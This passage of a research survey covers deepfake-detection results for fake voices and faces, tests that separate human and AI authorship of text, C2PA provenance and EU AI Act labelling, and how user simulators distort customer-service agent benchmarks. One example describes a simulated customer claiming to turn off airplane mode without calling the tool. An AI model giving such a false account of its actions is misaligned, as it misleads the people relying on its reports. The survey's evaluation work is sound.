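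Its answers, in per cent, were:

| True version | "Both real" | "Only the voice fake" | "Only the video fake" | "Both fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both real | 70.3 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 4.0 |
| Only the voice fake | 54.2 | 7.5 | 28.6 | 9.7 |
| Only the video fake | 31.1 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 15.2 |
| Both fake | 24.5 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 24.3 |

Gemini correctly identified 43.6% of the video-only fakes but only 7.5% of the voice-only fakes. It flagged 45.8% of the other voice-only fakes in some way, mostly by labeling only the video as fake. Many of these answers may be ordinary false alarms, because it also labeled only the video as fake in 23.7% of the entirely real clips.

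Adding the columns shows how often Gemini called the voice fake, whether alone or together with the video:

| | Real voice | Fake voice |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 6.1% | 17.2% |
| Fake video | 25.3% | 35.7% |

Replacing the voice raised these figures by 10 or 11 points, while replacing the video raised them by about 19. Gemini's verdict on the voice therefore depended more on the video than on the voice itself. The rows do not contain exactly the same mix of people, because some pairs failed the quality checks for one generator and not another. This is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

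An evaluator who tested only real clips and clips where just the voice was fake would have found only that the model was weak at detecting fake voices. Testing all four combinations of real and fake voices and faces also shows that the model labels real voices as fake when the face is fake.

### Removing one channel

To find out which channel the models were using, Raza and colleagues repeated the test with five models on a smaller set of clips. They removed either the sound or the picture and told the models which was missing. The results below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of fakes a model catches and the share of real tracks it accepts. Random guessing would score 50%.

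| Model | Judging | Picture and sound | Picture only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Video | 64.0 | 59.4 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Voice | 52.1 | 50.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Video | 51.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Voice | 51.8 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash made some use of the picture, and its performance fell to chance without it. Its judgements of the voice were close to chance in every condition, so interference from the picture can't be the only reason it judged voices poorly.

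Qwen3-Omni, by contrast, could detect some fake voices from the sound alone, but lost most of this ability when it also received the picture. Part of the fault was therefore in how it combined the two channels. Someone who tested it only on complete videos might miss this and conclude that it needed better audio processing.

Accuracy on the four-way question obscured these differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose slightly without the picture, from 32.0% to 33.2%, even though the model could no longer tell real video from fake. Removing the sound raised accuracy for three of the five models. Accuracy can rise without better detection if a model's answers happen to match the most common label.

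A model's explanation also does not reliably show which part is fake. Raza and colleagues asked models for written explanations and had another model score them from 0 to 10 against reference texts. Always answering that both tracks were real would have scored 4.76, more than any open model scored without extra training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.15, but it reported a swapped inner face in about half of all clips, including real ones.

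### Trained detectors and unfamiliar generators

Specialised training nearly solves the problem when the fakes come from generators the detector was trained on. A detector based on PE-AV, a model that processes sound and video, reached 98.4% on the four-way question. When Raza and colleagues left FaceFusion's clips out of the training data, the detector's accuracy on those clips and the real-video clips together was 78.3%, compared with 98.6% when FaceFusion was included.

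Leaving either of the other video generators out of training lowered the detector's score by less than one point. This result may not carry over to truly unfamiliar generators, though, because both belong to the Wan2.2 family and the detector still trained on one when the other was missing. MOZAIC also has only one voice converter, so it cannot show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar kind of fake voice.

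A drop in accuracy does not by itself show which tracks a detector labelled as fake. If a detector misses the swapped face in a clip where both tracks are fake, it will report that only the voice is fake, and this counts as one wrong answer like any other error. The table of true against predicted versions would show which mistake it made, as it did for Gemini.

Some researchers also train detectors to identify which generator made a fake. Ahmad, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints*, argue that this forces a detector to learn the traces each generator leaves, whereas a detector trained only on "real" and "fake" labels might learn accidental features of the dataset. Their detector identified the generator with 95.9% accuracy on familiar data, but it did not reliably detect fakes from generators absent from its training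 data.

### Human judges

People have similar trouble naming the altered part. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) showed paid online workers 96 videos, half from the AV-Deepfake1M dataset and half from the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC) dataset. Each half had 12 videos of each of the four kinds. Ten people judged each video, for a total of 960 judgments. Anyone who thought a video had been manipulated also had to say whether the audio, the video or both had been altered, and mark when the manipulation seemed to occur.

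The workers called the manipulated videos authentic in 54.7% of judgments on AV-Deepfake1M and 36.7% on TMC. They wrongly flagged authentic videos in 22.5% of judgments on each dataset.

For AV-Deepfake1M, the results by type were:

| Type of fake | Judgments | Flagged as manipulated | Right type, among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 120 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Video only | 120 | 41.7% | 42.0% |
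| Both | 120 | 39.2% | 19.1% |

Random guessing among the three types would be right a third of the time. The workers did somewhat better than that on audio-only and video-only fakes, but worse when both tracks were fake. They chose audio only in about half of the flagged judgments on these.

The last column leaves out everyone who was fooled. Of all 120 judgments on joint fakes, only 9 both flagged the video and named both tracks. An evaluator should report the two columns together, because a method that flags only the most obvious fakes could score high in the last column and still miss most fakes.

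On TMC, workers flagged the audio-only fakes more often, but they blamed the video alone in 72.1% of those judgments and the audio alone in 1.2%. They agreed fairly well about when the problem occurred. For the typical audio-only fake, 80% of the timestamps they marked fell within a narrow window around the median. The workers seem to have noticed the right kind of moment but mistakenly blamed the video.

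One possible explanation is that a mismatch between lips and speech doesn't show which of the two someone changed. If a forger replaces the speech, the original lip movements may look wrong. Soprano and colleagues did not test this. MOZAIC's converted voices keep the original timing, which removes much of the mismatch, so its results for models are not directly comparable with these results for people.

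Combining judgments can't correct an error that most of the judges share. When Soprano and colleagues took the most common manipulation type among the judgments that flagged each video, it was wrong for every audio-only fake in TMC and every joint fake in AV-Deepfake1M. The votes could help select videos for closer inspection, but not identify which tracks were manipulated.

### Who supplied the content and who supplied the wording

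A person and a model can contribute different things to a text, even though it has no separate tracks. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) introduced HART, a test that separates the source of a text's content from the source of its wording, again giving four labels.

An evaluator can also reduce the four labels to a yes-or-no answer in several ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D2C-Routing*, set out HART's three versions:

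| Text | Content | Wording | Any AI? | AI content? | Fully AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited human text | Human | Human | No | No | No |
| Human draft that AI has refined | Human | AI | Yes | No | No |
| AI draft in humanised wording | AI | Human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text straight from a model | AI | AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Ana writes an essay and has a model polish the wording, while Ben has a model write his essay and then rewords it himself. If their teacher asks whether any AI was used, the answer is yes for both essays, and if she asks whether they are fully AI-generated, the answer is no for both. Asking whether a model produced the content would distinguish them. None of these three questions is the correct one in general, since a language teacher might care about the wording and a history teacher about the argument.

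Under a strict "any AI?" rule, Ana could be in trouble even if AI only corrected a few verb endings, because her essay would be in the same category as one that a model wrote from start to finish. The four labels help only partly. If the correction counts as refinement by AI, her essay gets the same label as a draft that a model rephrased throughout. If it doesn't, someone has to decide how much correction would count as refinement.

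The word "human" in the third row describes how the text reads and may not identify who wrote it. According to *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which uses the HART data to test another detector, the revisions that make the AI drafts seem human come from models and software tools as well as from people. A text labeled as AI content in human wording may therefore contain no wording written by a person.

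Detectors can make some of these distinctions from the text alone. Bao and colleagues analysed content and wording separately, which raised the AUC for detecting AI content from 0.705 with existing detectors to 0.849. They reasoned that rewording a text changes its surface but leaves much of its content in place.

Chen and colleagues trained separate parts of their detector on the two questions, then combined the results into one of the four labels. For each label, they set the threshold so that the detector wrongly gave it to 1% of the other texts. On average, the detector found 86% of the texts with the label. The hardest distinction was between AI drafts in humanised wording and texts straight from a model. The HART labels are also least clear about who did what in these cases, though Chen and colleagues do not test whether that causes the errors.

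### How much editing, and where

The detector EditLens avoids some of the trouble with yes-or-no labels by scoring the degree of AI editing in each text. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), scores below 0.16 count as human, those from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and those above 0.63 as AI-generated. With these thresholds, a small difference in the score can still change the writer's label, so it helps to report the score as well.

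A single score for a whole text can't show which passages a model changed. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a detector to judge each word. To make the training labels, the researchers aligned human texts with AI-edited versions and sorted the words of each edited version into three types. A word that was already in the original counts as unedited. A replacement gets an intensity from 0 to 1, depending on how much the meaning has changed, and an insertion gets 1. Deleted words get no label because they don't appear in the edited text.

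The results for a whole text have two parts, which multiply to give the overall amount of editing:

S = Q × M

Q is the scope, the proportion of words that the model edited. M is the average intensity of those edits, and S is the overall magnitude. Some invented examples show why it is useful to keep Q and M separate:

| Edit to a 500-word essay | Words edited | Q | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few grammar corrections | 15 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 |
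| Light polishing throughout | 300 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Heavy rewriting of one paragraph | 75 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The last two essays have the same overall score, but a reader who wanted to know who made the main argument would probably be much more concerned about the rewritten paragraph. The grammar corrections would hardly matter to that reader. An "any AI?" rule would give the same answer for all three essays.

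The experiments partly support this use. When an AI writing tool edited human text with the instruction "Fix any mistakes", MixDetect's scores changed only slightly. The overall score rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited AI-generated text, and stayed nearly the same when people edited human text.

The evidence is weaker for single words. MixDetect's AUC for finding edited words was 0.885, but its estimates of how heavily a replaced word had changed correlated at only 0.384 with the reference values. These results are good enough to point a reader to a passage, but not to prove who wrote a particular word.

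MixDetect's overall scores also correlate closely with those of EditLens (0.913 for the main version). Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on data from EditLens, so this correlation is not independent confirmation.

Detectors like these receive only the finished text, so they must infer how it was written from patterns. Some patterns are strong on average. In one comparison in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. But some people use the word without help, and a detector cannot distinguish them from people who used AI by that word alone. Ana's earlier drafts would be much better evidence because they could show exactly which words the grammar tool changed.

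### Provenance records in C2PA

A record made during editing can preserve this kind of history. The best-known standard for such records in media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. The standard lets a camera, an AI generator or an editing program attach a signed record, called a manifest, to the file it produces. The manifest can include what the program did, which files it used and whether a generative model was involved.

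The files that go into a composite are its ingredients. If an editor combines a camera recording of a newsreader with a cloned voice, the finished video's manifest can list both files as ingredients. If each file has its own manifest, the finished video can carry both manifests too, so a viewer's software can trace the picture to a camera and the sound to a voice generator. This would answer the question that Gemini and the human judges found hard, without anyone looking for traces in the pixels.

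The manifest also contains a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the content. If someone later changes the video without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches. The mismatch shows that the video was changed, but not how or by whom.

The record is complete only if every program that handles the file adds to it. If the voice file had no manifest, the finished video may list it as an ingredient with no history. The signature shows which program or organisation signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't prove that everything in it is true. A camera pointed at a screen showing a deepfake can correctly record that it captured the picture. The same would have been true of the Ningbo police camera when it photographed the bus advertisement.

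Many websites remove metadata, including the manifest, from uploaded files, and screenshots and screen recordings don't copy it. Without the manifest, the file alone can't show whether it came from a camera or generator that never made one, or from a program whose manifest was removed. A missing manifest is therefore not good evidence that a file is fake, since ordinary cameras don't make manifests, or that it is authentic, since someone may have removed the manifest.

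An invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound, can survive some of these changes and can also point to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. For a composite, the checking software needs to report which track contains the watermark. If it finds one in the cloned voice but reports only that the file contains AI-generated material, a viewer may wrongly conclude that the face is fake too.

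### Labels under EU rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required marks and labels on some AI-generated and AI-altered content. Providers, who supply AI systems, must make their systems' output detectable by software. Deployers, who use the systems, must tell people when they publish deepfakes or certain texts on matters of public interest. Systems already on the market before the rules took effect had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to meeting these duties.

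The marking duty applies to manipulated content as well as fully generated content. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* that the duty may cover single-purpose tools, such as voice cloners. The provider of a voice cloner might then have to mark the audio, and anyone who published a deepfake combining that audio with real footage would have to label it. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, explains that the code recommends combining several techniques, such as metadata and invisible watermarks. This would give some protection if one of them is lost.

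The code is voluntary, but it provides a set of icons that deployers can use to meet their labelling duty. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, there are three:

| Icon | Intended use |
|---|---|
| Basic | General disclosure that AI was involved |
| Fully AI-generated | Content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control |
| Partially AI-modified | Existing human-made content that someone altered with AI |

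These icons distinguish a wholly generated video from an altered one, but they don't distinguish a fake voice from a fake face, since both would normally fall under "partially AI-modified". Some composites also fit the descriptions poorly. When Wan2.2-S2V generates a video from a real recording of someone's speech, every frame is AI-generated but the voice is human. When a person rewords an AI draft, "modified" seems wrong because there was no human original, and "fully AI-generated" is doubtful because a person controlled the wording.

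CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that publishers can add their own text to the basic icon, or a second layer of information that opens when someone selects the icon. A broadcaster could use either to specify "Real footage, AI-generated voice".

Unlike an "any AI?" test, the rules exempt some light editing. *Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that the marking duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Heise online's *AI Transparency*, an article on the draft guidelines, gives automatic grammar correction as an example, provided it does not substantially alter the content. Ana's corrected essay would therefore probably need no mark. A tool that rewrote her argument would be harder to exempt, and the word "substantially" leaves room for dispute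 about cases in between.

Published text has another exemption. CADE notes that deployers do not have to disclose AI involvement if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written article on a matter of public interest without the label it would otherwise need, if an editor reviewed the article and the newspaper took responsibility for it. This means readers cannot take a missing label as evidence that a person wrote the text.

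## Customer-service tests: agent, user or test at fault

A customer-service agent draws on the customer's messages, the company's policy and the records its tools return. In tests, a language model called a user simulator usually plays the customer. If the simulator asks for the wrong thing, or the test expects the wrong result, the agent can fail the test even though it handled the task correctly.

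Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. The simulator receives instructions about who it is playing and what that customer wants, which the agent cannot see. A database holds the orders or reservations. When the simulator ends the conversation, a program calculates the score from the final database and the agent's messages:

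r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Each is otherwise 0, and the run fails if either is 0.

### How each part can cause a failure

In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and gives the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Some invented mistakes show how this task could go wrong:

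| Part at fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agent | It exchanges the chair instead of returning the bottle |
| User simulator | It asks for the exchange, although its instructions favour the return |
| Database and tools | A bug prevents the return tool from saving the change |
| Scoring | The answer key contains the wrong amount, so the agent's correct figure does not match |

In all four cases r is 0, and the agent's success rate falls. The score can also be too high. If the agent returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, it would break the shop's policy but still pass.

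Yao and colleagues read the 40 conversations that a GPT-4o agent failed in one run of the shop tasks. They traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in the simulator's instructions, which they then fixed, and attributed the other 36 to the agent. In about 55% of those 36, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it left part of the request undone.

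Later checks found more faults in the test itself. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The top score there is 58.4%, or about 29 tasks. Only 26 tasks are sound, so the leading agent must have passed some faulty ones, perhaps because the fault did not matter in that run or because the agent's mistake matched the answer key. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, the top score is 83.1%. The two scores may belong to different agents, so the gap is only a rough guide to how many failures the faulty tasks caused.

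### Labels for the party at fault

The code repository for *τ-bench*, a test developed by the company Sierra, includes a tool that asks a language model to diagnose failed conversations. The model assigns the fault to the user, the agent or the environment. It then chooses one of four fault types: the agent completed only part of the goal, used the wrong tool, gave a tool the wrong argument or took an unintended action. It also writes a description for each label. Sierra warns that the labels may be inaccurate.

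These labels would separate the first two rows of Mei's table, but a database bug and a wrong answer key would probably both count as "environment". Each failure is also assigned to a single party, although more than one can be at fault. In one conversation that Yao and colleagues describe, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer approved it without checking its features.

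*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) is a version of the test with emotional customers. Its judge can handle the lamp case better. It lists every error it finds in a failed conversation, with the source, severity and turn of each, so it could list both the recommendation and the approval. However, it can attribute errors only to the agent or the user. It also receives the expected sequence of actions, and if that sequence is wrong, the judge may blame an agent that did the right thing.

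### Changing only the simulator

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the simulator counterfactually by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing the model that played the customer. They ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each customer model.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
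| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The same agent scored almost nine points higher when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was better at playing a customer or had seen the tasks during training.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the evidence is mixed on whether stronger agents depend less on the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks with seven different simulators. Its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, though they ran each task only once per simulator. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which uses a different set of tool-use tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent's scores varied little across simulators, with a standard deviation of about two points.

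Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulators followed their own instructions, and found a violation in 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points, compared with about 52 for straying from the customer's goal. Early disclosure also made the agent's work easier, with about one fewer tool call in the successful conversations where it happened. An agent can therefore get undeserved credit, as well as undeserved blame, because of a simulator's mistakes.

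The simulator's instructions matter too. The simulator caused more failures in *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, than in another Japanese version, and the paper points to the two simulators' different prompts.

### Replacing the simulator with people

Seshadri and colleagues then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five runs with a simulated user had succeeded, from none to all five. This selection made the agent's average success rate with the simulator 50%, while its rate with American participants was 45.2%.

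The averages are close, but they hide larger differences within the levels. Seshadri and colleagues measured these with an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ w_i × |h_i − s_i|

For difficulty level i, h_i is the agent's success rate with people, s_i is its success rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of human conversations at that level. The result for American participants was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%.

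Chance probably explains part of the improvement on the hardest tasks. An agent that fails a task five times might still succeed on the sixth attempt with the same simulator, so tasks chosen for having no successes will tend to look easier on a repeat run. This selection effect does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

Success rates also differed among Americans, at 50.6% for White participants who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The simulator was also a poorer substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3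 points compared with 11.7.

The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English. Each conversation had only one customer, so it was simple to count results by group, but the cause of the gap is harder to find. The agent may have misread AAVE speakers' messages more often, or those speakers may have given it different details. The study also cannot separate the effects of race and dialect, because the two groups differed in both.

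### Who the annotators blamed

To compare the causes of failure, Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They assigned the blame as follows, in per cent:

| Who played the customer | Agent blamed | User blamed | Both blamed | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9 | 40.0 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| People | 24.5 | 62.2 | 11.1 | 2.2 |

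Seshadri and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may exaggerate the agent's own mistakes and hide the difficulties that arise with real customers. The sample is large enough to suggest a difference but not to measure it precisely. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference in the user's share runs from about 2 to 42 points.

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and report no measure of how often they agreed. They could probably guess which customers were simulated, since those customers used polite phrases about twice as often as people did, and this might have influenced whom they blamed. Independent annotators would give better evidence if they read conversations rewritten to remove the differences in style.

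The agent's 24.5% share excludes the five human conversations in the "both" column. Including them raises it to about 36%.

### Is "user error" a fair label?

The label is fair when the user makes success impossible. If a customer gives a false order number and insists that it is correct, a better agent would also fail, and an engineer who blamed the agent would look for a fault that is not there. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests agents that have to search through documents, similarly calls a user's error critical if it can prevent success "even for a correct agent".

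Role-playing also creates errors that a real customer could not make. Suppose a participant playing Mei forgets to ask how much each option would save. The agent does everything the participant asks but fails the test because its messages do not include the two amounts. A real customer who did not ask would have no complaint. The participant departed from the script, but the scoring rule turns this into a failure by the agent.

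However, customers are often vague, impatient or unaware of the rules, and handling this is part of the agent's job. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator has limits, but suggest that "the onus is on the agents to handle diverse users". In one of their examples, a customer wanted to exchange two items but approved exchanging only the first. The shop allowed one exchange per order, so the second became impossible. The customer did not know the rule, but the agent had it in its policy and should have asked about both items first. *AppWorld-UL* also counts it as an agent failure when the agent does not notice that a request needs clarification.

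Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested agents on the same tasks with cooperative and difficult simulated customers. The difficult customers asked for unavailable services, wandered off topic, lost their temper or sent incomplete messages. The researchers used a language model to check that each customer had still supplied everything the agent needed, and repeated any conversation that failed the check. Success rates still fell significantly, and it is hard to blame the drop on customers withholding information.

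If a reasonable question or check by the agent would have prevented the failure, the agent should bear at least part of the blame, even if the customer was careless. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the high share of user errors among people to "ambiguity, misunderstandings, or partial compliance". This standard would probably reassign many of the ambiguous cases to the agent or to "both".

The choice can change an agent's score considerably. If the blame shares applied to all the failures with American participants, leaving out those blamed only on the user would raise the success rate from 45% to about 69%. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent should care more about the lower figure, because its customers will make the same mistakes. An engineer improving the agent needs to know which failures the agent could have prevented.

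### What the customers thought

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale and with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

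The simulators tended to be more cooperative than people and to give more information at the start. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The four models trained to imitate people or play roles produced lower success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism. Asking GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human customers made it less polite, as intended, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

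After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that τ-bench scored as passes.

A customer may not notice that the agent has ordered the wrong lamp or charged the wrong card, but the database comparison will detect the error, so the test was not necessarily at fault in those 70.6% of failures. But the faulty airline tasks show that the answer key is sometimes wrong too. To settle a disagreement, someone has to compare the database, the policy and the customer's request.

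*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) used a language model to help assign blame for failures in 483 of the conversations that people had in this study. It attributed no more than about a quarter of the failures to the user, far below the 62.2% in *Lost in Simulation*. The newer agent may have coped better with unclear requests. Zhou and colleagues had also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants played their part badly, which would have removed some user errors from the count. Different labelling rules could also explain some of the gap, so the two percentages do not measure how much agents have improved.

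### Constraining or removing the user

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tried to make simulators more reliable by giving them tools. In its new telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone. When the agent asks the customer to check the signal or turn off airplane mode, the simulator calls a tool, and the result depends on the phone's recorded state. The researchers built the tasks from small faults with known fixes, and a program checked that the fixes solved each task.

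Two annotators reviewed each conversation in a sample for simulator errors. An error was critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task and benign otherwise. The last column gives the overall failure rate of GPT-4.1, the agent in the sample.

| Tasks | Conversations reviewed | Critical errors | Benign errors | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 44% |
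| Shop | 50 | 12% | 28% | 26% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 66% |

If the reviewed conversations were typical, critical simulator errors, rather than agent errors, could account for nearly half of the failures in the shop tasks (12 of every 26), about 30% in the airline tasks and 9% in the telecom tasks.

Barres and colleagues credit customer tools for the lower error rate in telecom. This is plausible, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and there were only three critical errors in telecom, compared with six in the shop tasks. Running the same tasks with and without customer tools would be a better test. *τ-Knowledge* found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations, an even lower rate.

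Giving a simulated customer tools does not stop it from making false statements. In one telecom conversation that Jain and Sandhu describe, the simulated customer told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool. The phone stayed in airplane mode, but the agent still passed the test.

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer. The agent received a summary of the problem and controlled every tool, including those on the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher than with a customer, and that of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was 25 points higher. In separate runs, they kept the customer but gave the agent the correct sequence of actions. This raised success rates too, especially for o4-mini, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty.

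Barres and colleagues attribute the agent's lower success rate with a customer to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating. Critical simulator errors are probably too rare in telecom to explain most of the drop. However, the summary the agent received when working without a customer also stated what would count as success, which a customer might not have explained clearly. Giving the agent the same summary while keeping the customer would help separate the benefit of better information from the benefit of not having to guide someone.

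## Assistants that serve several users in one conversation

Each customer-service test had one customer per conversation. An assistant in a team's group chat receives messages from several people, so it has to keep track of who said what. An instruction carries only the authority of the person who gave it, and an answer may reach someone who should not see it.

Chat software records who sent each message, but that label can get lost afterwards. Standard chat formats have a single "user" role, so developers put everyone's messages under it and write the names into the text, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one person but came to involve others, and found that the recurring problems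 included errors about who said what.

### Ana's budget

Suppose Ana writes in a group chat that a project's budget is 40,000, and Ben writes that it is 60,000. A month later, Ana asks the assistant what she said about the budget, and it tells her that she approved 60,000. The figure is Ben's, and neither of them approved anything. If Ben runs the finance department, the budget may be 60,000, but the answer still misreports what Ana said.

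After a month, the assistant probably no longer has the whole chat in its context. It relies on a memory system, which stores messages or notes about them, searches the store when someone asks a question, and passes a few results to the model. Each of these steps could have produced the error:

| Fault | What an evaluator would find | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker label lost at storage | The stored note reads "Budget approved: 60,000", with no name | Compare the stored notes with the original messages |
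| Wrong item retrieved | The store has both statements under the right names, but the model received only Ben's | Compare the retrieved notes with the store |
| Right item misread | The model received "Ana: the budget is 40,000" and still gave Ben's figure | Rerun the question with only Ana's statement in the context |

The checks work best in this order. If the stored note has lost Ana's name, a search for her statements will also fail, and an engineer who looked only at the search results would wrongly blame the search. Some memory systems also replace an old value with a newer one, which is a storage fault too, because Ben's message should not have deleted what Ana said.

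The evaluator can run a counterfactual test by adding Ana's original statement to the model's input and asking the question again. If the answer is now correct, the fault was in storage or retrieval.

### Memory systems against a keyword search

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 120,000 generated workplace messages, 30,000 in each of four fields such as finance and healthcare. A program first built a graph of projects, topics, phases of work and people. It then followed links in the graph to choose each message's author and place in the discussion. About 60% of the messages were replies, 20% started new threads and 20% moved to a related project. GPT-5 wrote the text to suit the author's role and the recent messages. The program also added mistakes, disagreements and reversed decisions.

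Every question comes from a particular participant, because the right answer can depend on who asks. Some questions are in the first person, so the system has to work out who "I" is. Others use the asker's term for something that a colleague called by another name. Other questions cover decisions that changed, dates, facts spread over several messages, and things that nobody mentioned. The questions about changed decisions mostly test whether a system knows the group's latest position, so a system could answer them correctly and still confuse who said what, for example by telling Ana that she had approved Ben's figure.

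The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six question types and overall. BM25 is a standard keyword search over the original messages, and text-embedding-3-large searches the same messages by similarity of meaning. GraphRAG searches a graph built from the messages. The other five are memory systems for agents.

| System | First person | Different terms | Changed decisions | Never mentioned | All six types |
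|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41 | 14 | 25 | 78 | 43 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 47 | 22 | 23 | 75 | 38 |
| GraphRAG | 14 | 20 | 14 | 67 | 21 |
| Mem0 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 83 | 26 |
| MemGPT | 29 | 21 | 18 | 78 | 28 |
| A-Mem | 47 | 26 | 22 | 68 | 35 |
| HippoRAG | 43 | 30 | 27 | 75 | 40 |
| Hindsight | 41 | 38 | 18 | 77 | 46 |

Only Hindsight beat the keyword search, BM25, overall, by about three points. Building Hindsight's memory cost an average of $32 per field in calls to AI models, while BM25 needed no such calls. The first-person scores are consistent with a set of only 49 questions, so the gap between 47% and 41% would be three answers.

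The low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The test included only questions that a retrieval-based system had failed to answer, so the 46% figure is a poor guide to how often memory works in ordinary use. This filter may also have disadvantaged systems similar to the one used for filtering.

Yang, Lai and colleagues then checked whether the message containing the answer had reached the model. It had not for 41–79% of questions, depending on the system. For another 7–24%, the model received the message and still answered wrongly. They conclude that most of the damage happens when systems store the messages. However, the cases where the message did not reach the model include both lost labels and failed searches, and one question they traced through every system shows examples of each.

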